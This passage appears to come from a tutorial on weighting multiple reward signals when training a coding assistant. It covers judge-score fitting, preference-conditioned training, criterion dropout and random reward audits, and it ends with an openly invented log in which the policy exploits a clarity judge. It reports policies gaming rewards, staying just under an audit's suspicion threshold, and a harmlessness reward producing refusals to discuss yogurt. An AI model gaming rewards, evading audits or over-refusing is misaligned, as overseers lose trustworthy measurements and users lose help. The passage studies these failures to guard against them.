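In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the unfinished work of coding agents on several criteria. They then looked for weights that made the combined scores agree with the final test results. To keep the weights from fitting noise in the judge model's scores, they made 200 altered copies of the scores. In each copy, every score on the five-point scale had a 10% chance of moving down by one and a 10% chance of moving up by one. They chose the weights with the best average agreement across the copies, allowing at most six criteria to have nonzero weights.

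The fitted weights picked the better of two attempts 72.9% of the time on held-out pairs, compared with 66.4% for the weights a language model originally assigned. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the artificial noise. The held-out pairs also came from the same attempts as the pairs used for fitting, so the result is probably better than it would be on new work. During later training, the scores agreed with the test results on only 60.9% of pairs, partly because the policy's behavior had changed.

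The search takes little compute because it reuses stored scores. But the artificial errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so the method doesn't protect against a judge that consistently prefers bullet points. Yao and colleagues point out that larger batches don't remove such a bias either. To check the clarity scores for this bias, the company would first need an outcome it trusts, such as whether beginners succeeded in modifying the program.

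#### Letting users choose the balance

The company could train one model that accepts different balances instead of settling on one. Lee and colleagues put the preference in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and trained the model on the matching weighted sum of the rewards. Training took 8.95 GPU-hours, about as much as each of eleven separate models with different fixed weights, which took 101.94 GPU-hours in total.

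If training samples preferences from a fixed distribution, the model may do badly on the harder ones. MAESTRO reduces this problem by shifting training toward the preferences on which the current model does worst. But when two objectives barely conflict, there is little to adjust. With one pair of reward models for summaries, the responses were nearly identical whatever preference the prompt specified.

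For the coding assistant, users could choose between brief and thorough explanations while the company enforced a minimum level of correctness. A user who asked for more clarity would still get whatever the clarity judge rewards, just as a request for maximum harmlessness produced refusals to discuss yogurt.

#### Changing what the policy can exploit

Gating brevity on correctness protects only correctness. Yang and colleagues studied rewards made up of many criteria and randomly dropped 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, dropping the same ones for all answers to a prompt. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the same trick at every step, and it requires no extra judging. It raised the late-training score from the stronger judge by up to 7 points but did not stop the score from declining. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak when all criteria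 were kept and 16.4 points when half were dropped.

Wang and colleagues instead audited some responses during training, replacing the training reward with the score from the stronger reward models and subtracting a penalty if the original reward had been much too high. For the same expected penalty, frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate with an independent judge by about 4 points. Random audits were as effective, per audit, as audits of suspicious responses, and there was some sign that policies learned to stay just below the threshold for suspicion. A measure used this way is part of the training reward, so the company would need a different one for its final audit.

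### An invented log

The numbers below are invented. The validation score is 0.5 times correctness plus 0.25 times brevity plus 0.25 times the judge's clarity rating. The weights are listed in the same order, and the limits are the ones suggested above. For the audit measure, 200 new beginners at each checkpoint read an explanation and try to modify the program. The last column gives the derivative for brevity minus the derivative for clarity, divided by the standard error of that difference.

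| Step | Weights | Correctness | Brevity | Clarity (judge) | Validation score | Beginners who succeed | Derivative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 62% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.53, 0.25, 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.600 | 66% | 2.3 |
| 200 | 0.57, 0.25, 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.650 | 67% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.685 | 59% | 3.4 |
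| 400 | 0.57, 0.28, 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.710 | 51% | 3.1 |

Until step 200, the validation score and the beginners' success rate rise together. After that, the score gains another 0.060 while the success rate falls by 16 points, or 3.3 standard errors. Measuring from the peak exaggerates the fall somewhat, but the final rate is also 11 points, or 2.2 standard errors, below the rate at step 0.

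Noise in the hypergradient is an unlikely cause, since the derivative for brevity was more than two standard errors above the derivative for clarity at every checkpoint. A larger validation set with the same judge would probably have moved the weights in the same direction. The clarity weight has been at its floor since step 300 and would have fallen further without it.

Brevity accounts for 0.045 of the last 0.060 gain in the validation score, and correctness for the rest. The company never decided to accept less clarity in exchange for shorter answers, though it might have been willing to. The judge's rating stayed at 0.64 while beginners did worse, so the loss of clarity did not lower the validation score.

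This points to the clarity score, but brevity may also have gained weight because it improves quickly. The approver therefore looks at two assistants that the company trained with fixed weights, using the same total compute. The one with the better validation score used weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and reached a validation score of 0.680 and a success rate of 66%. Compared with that assistant, the one trained with learned weights scored 0.030 higher on validation but 15 points lower on the audit measure. If the fixed-weight assistant had declined as much, the learned weights would not have been the cause, and the company would have had to replace the clarity judge before training again with any weights.

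The approver rejects the assistant from step 400. The one from step 200 has a lower validation score than the fixed-weight assistant and about the same success rate, so the approver selects the fixed-weight assistant, provided it also does well with the beginners and prompts reserved for the final decision. Before learning weights again, the company should replace the judge's rating in the validation score with the beginners' results and find a new measure for auditing clarity.
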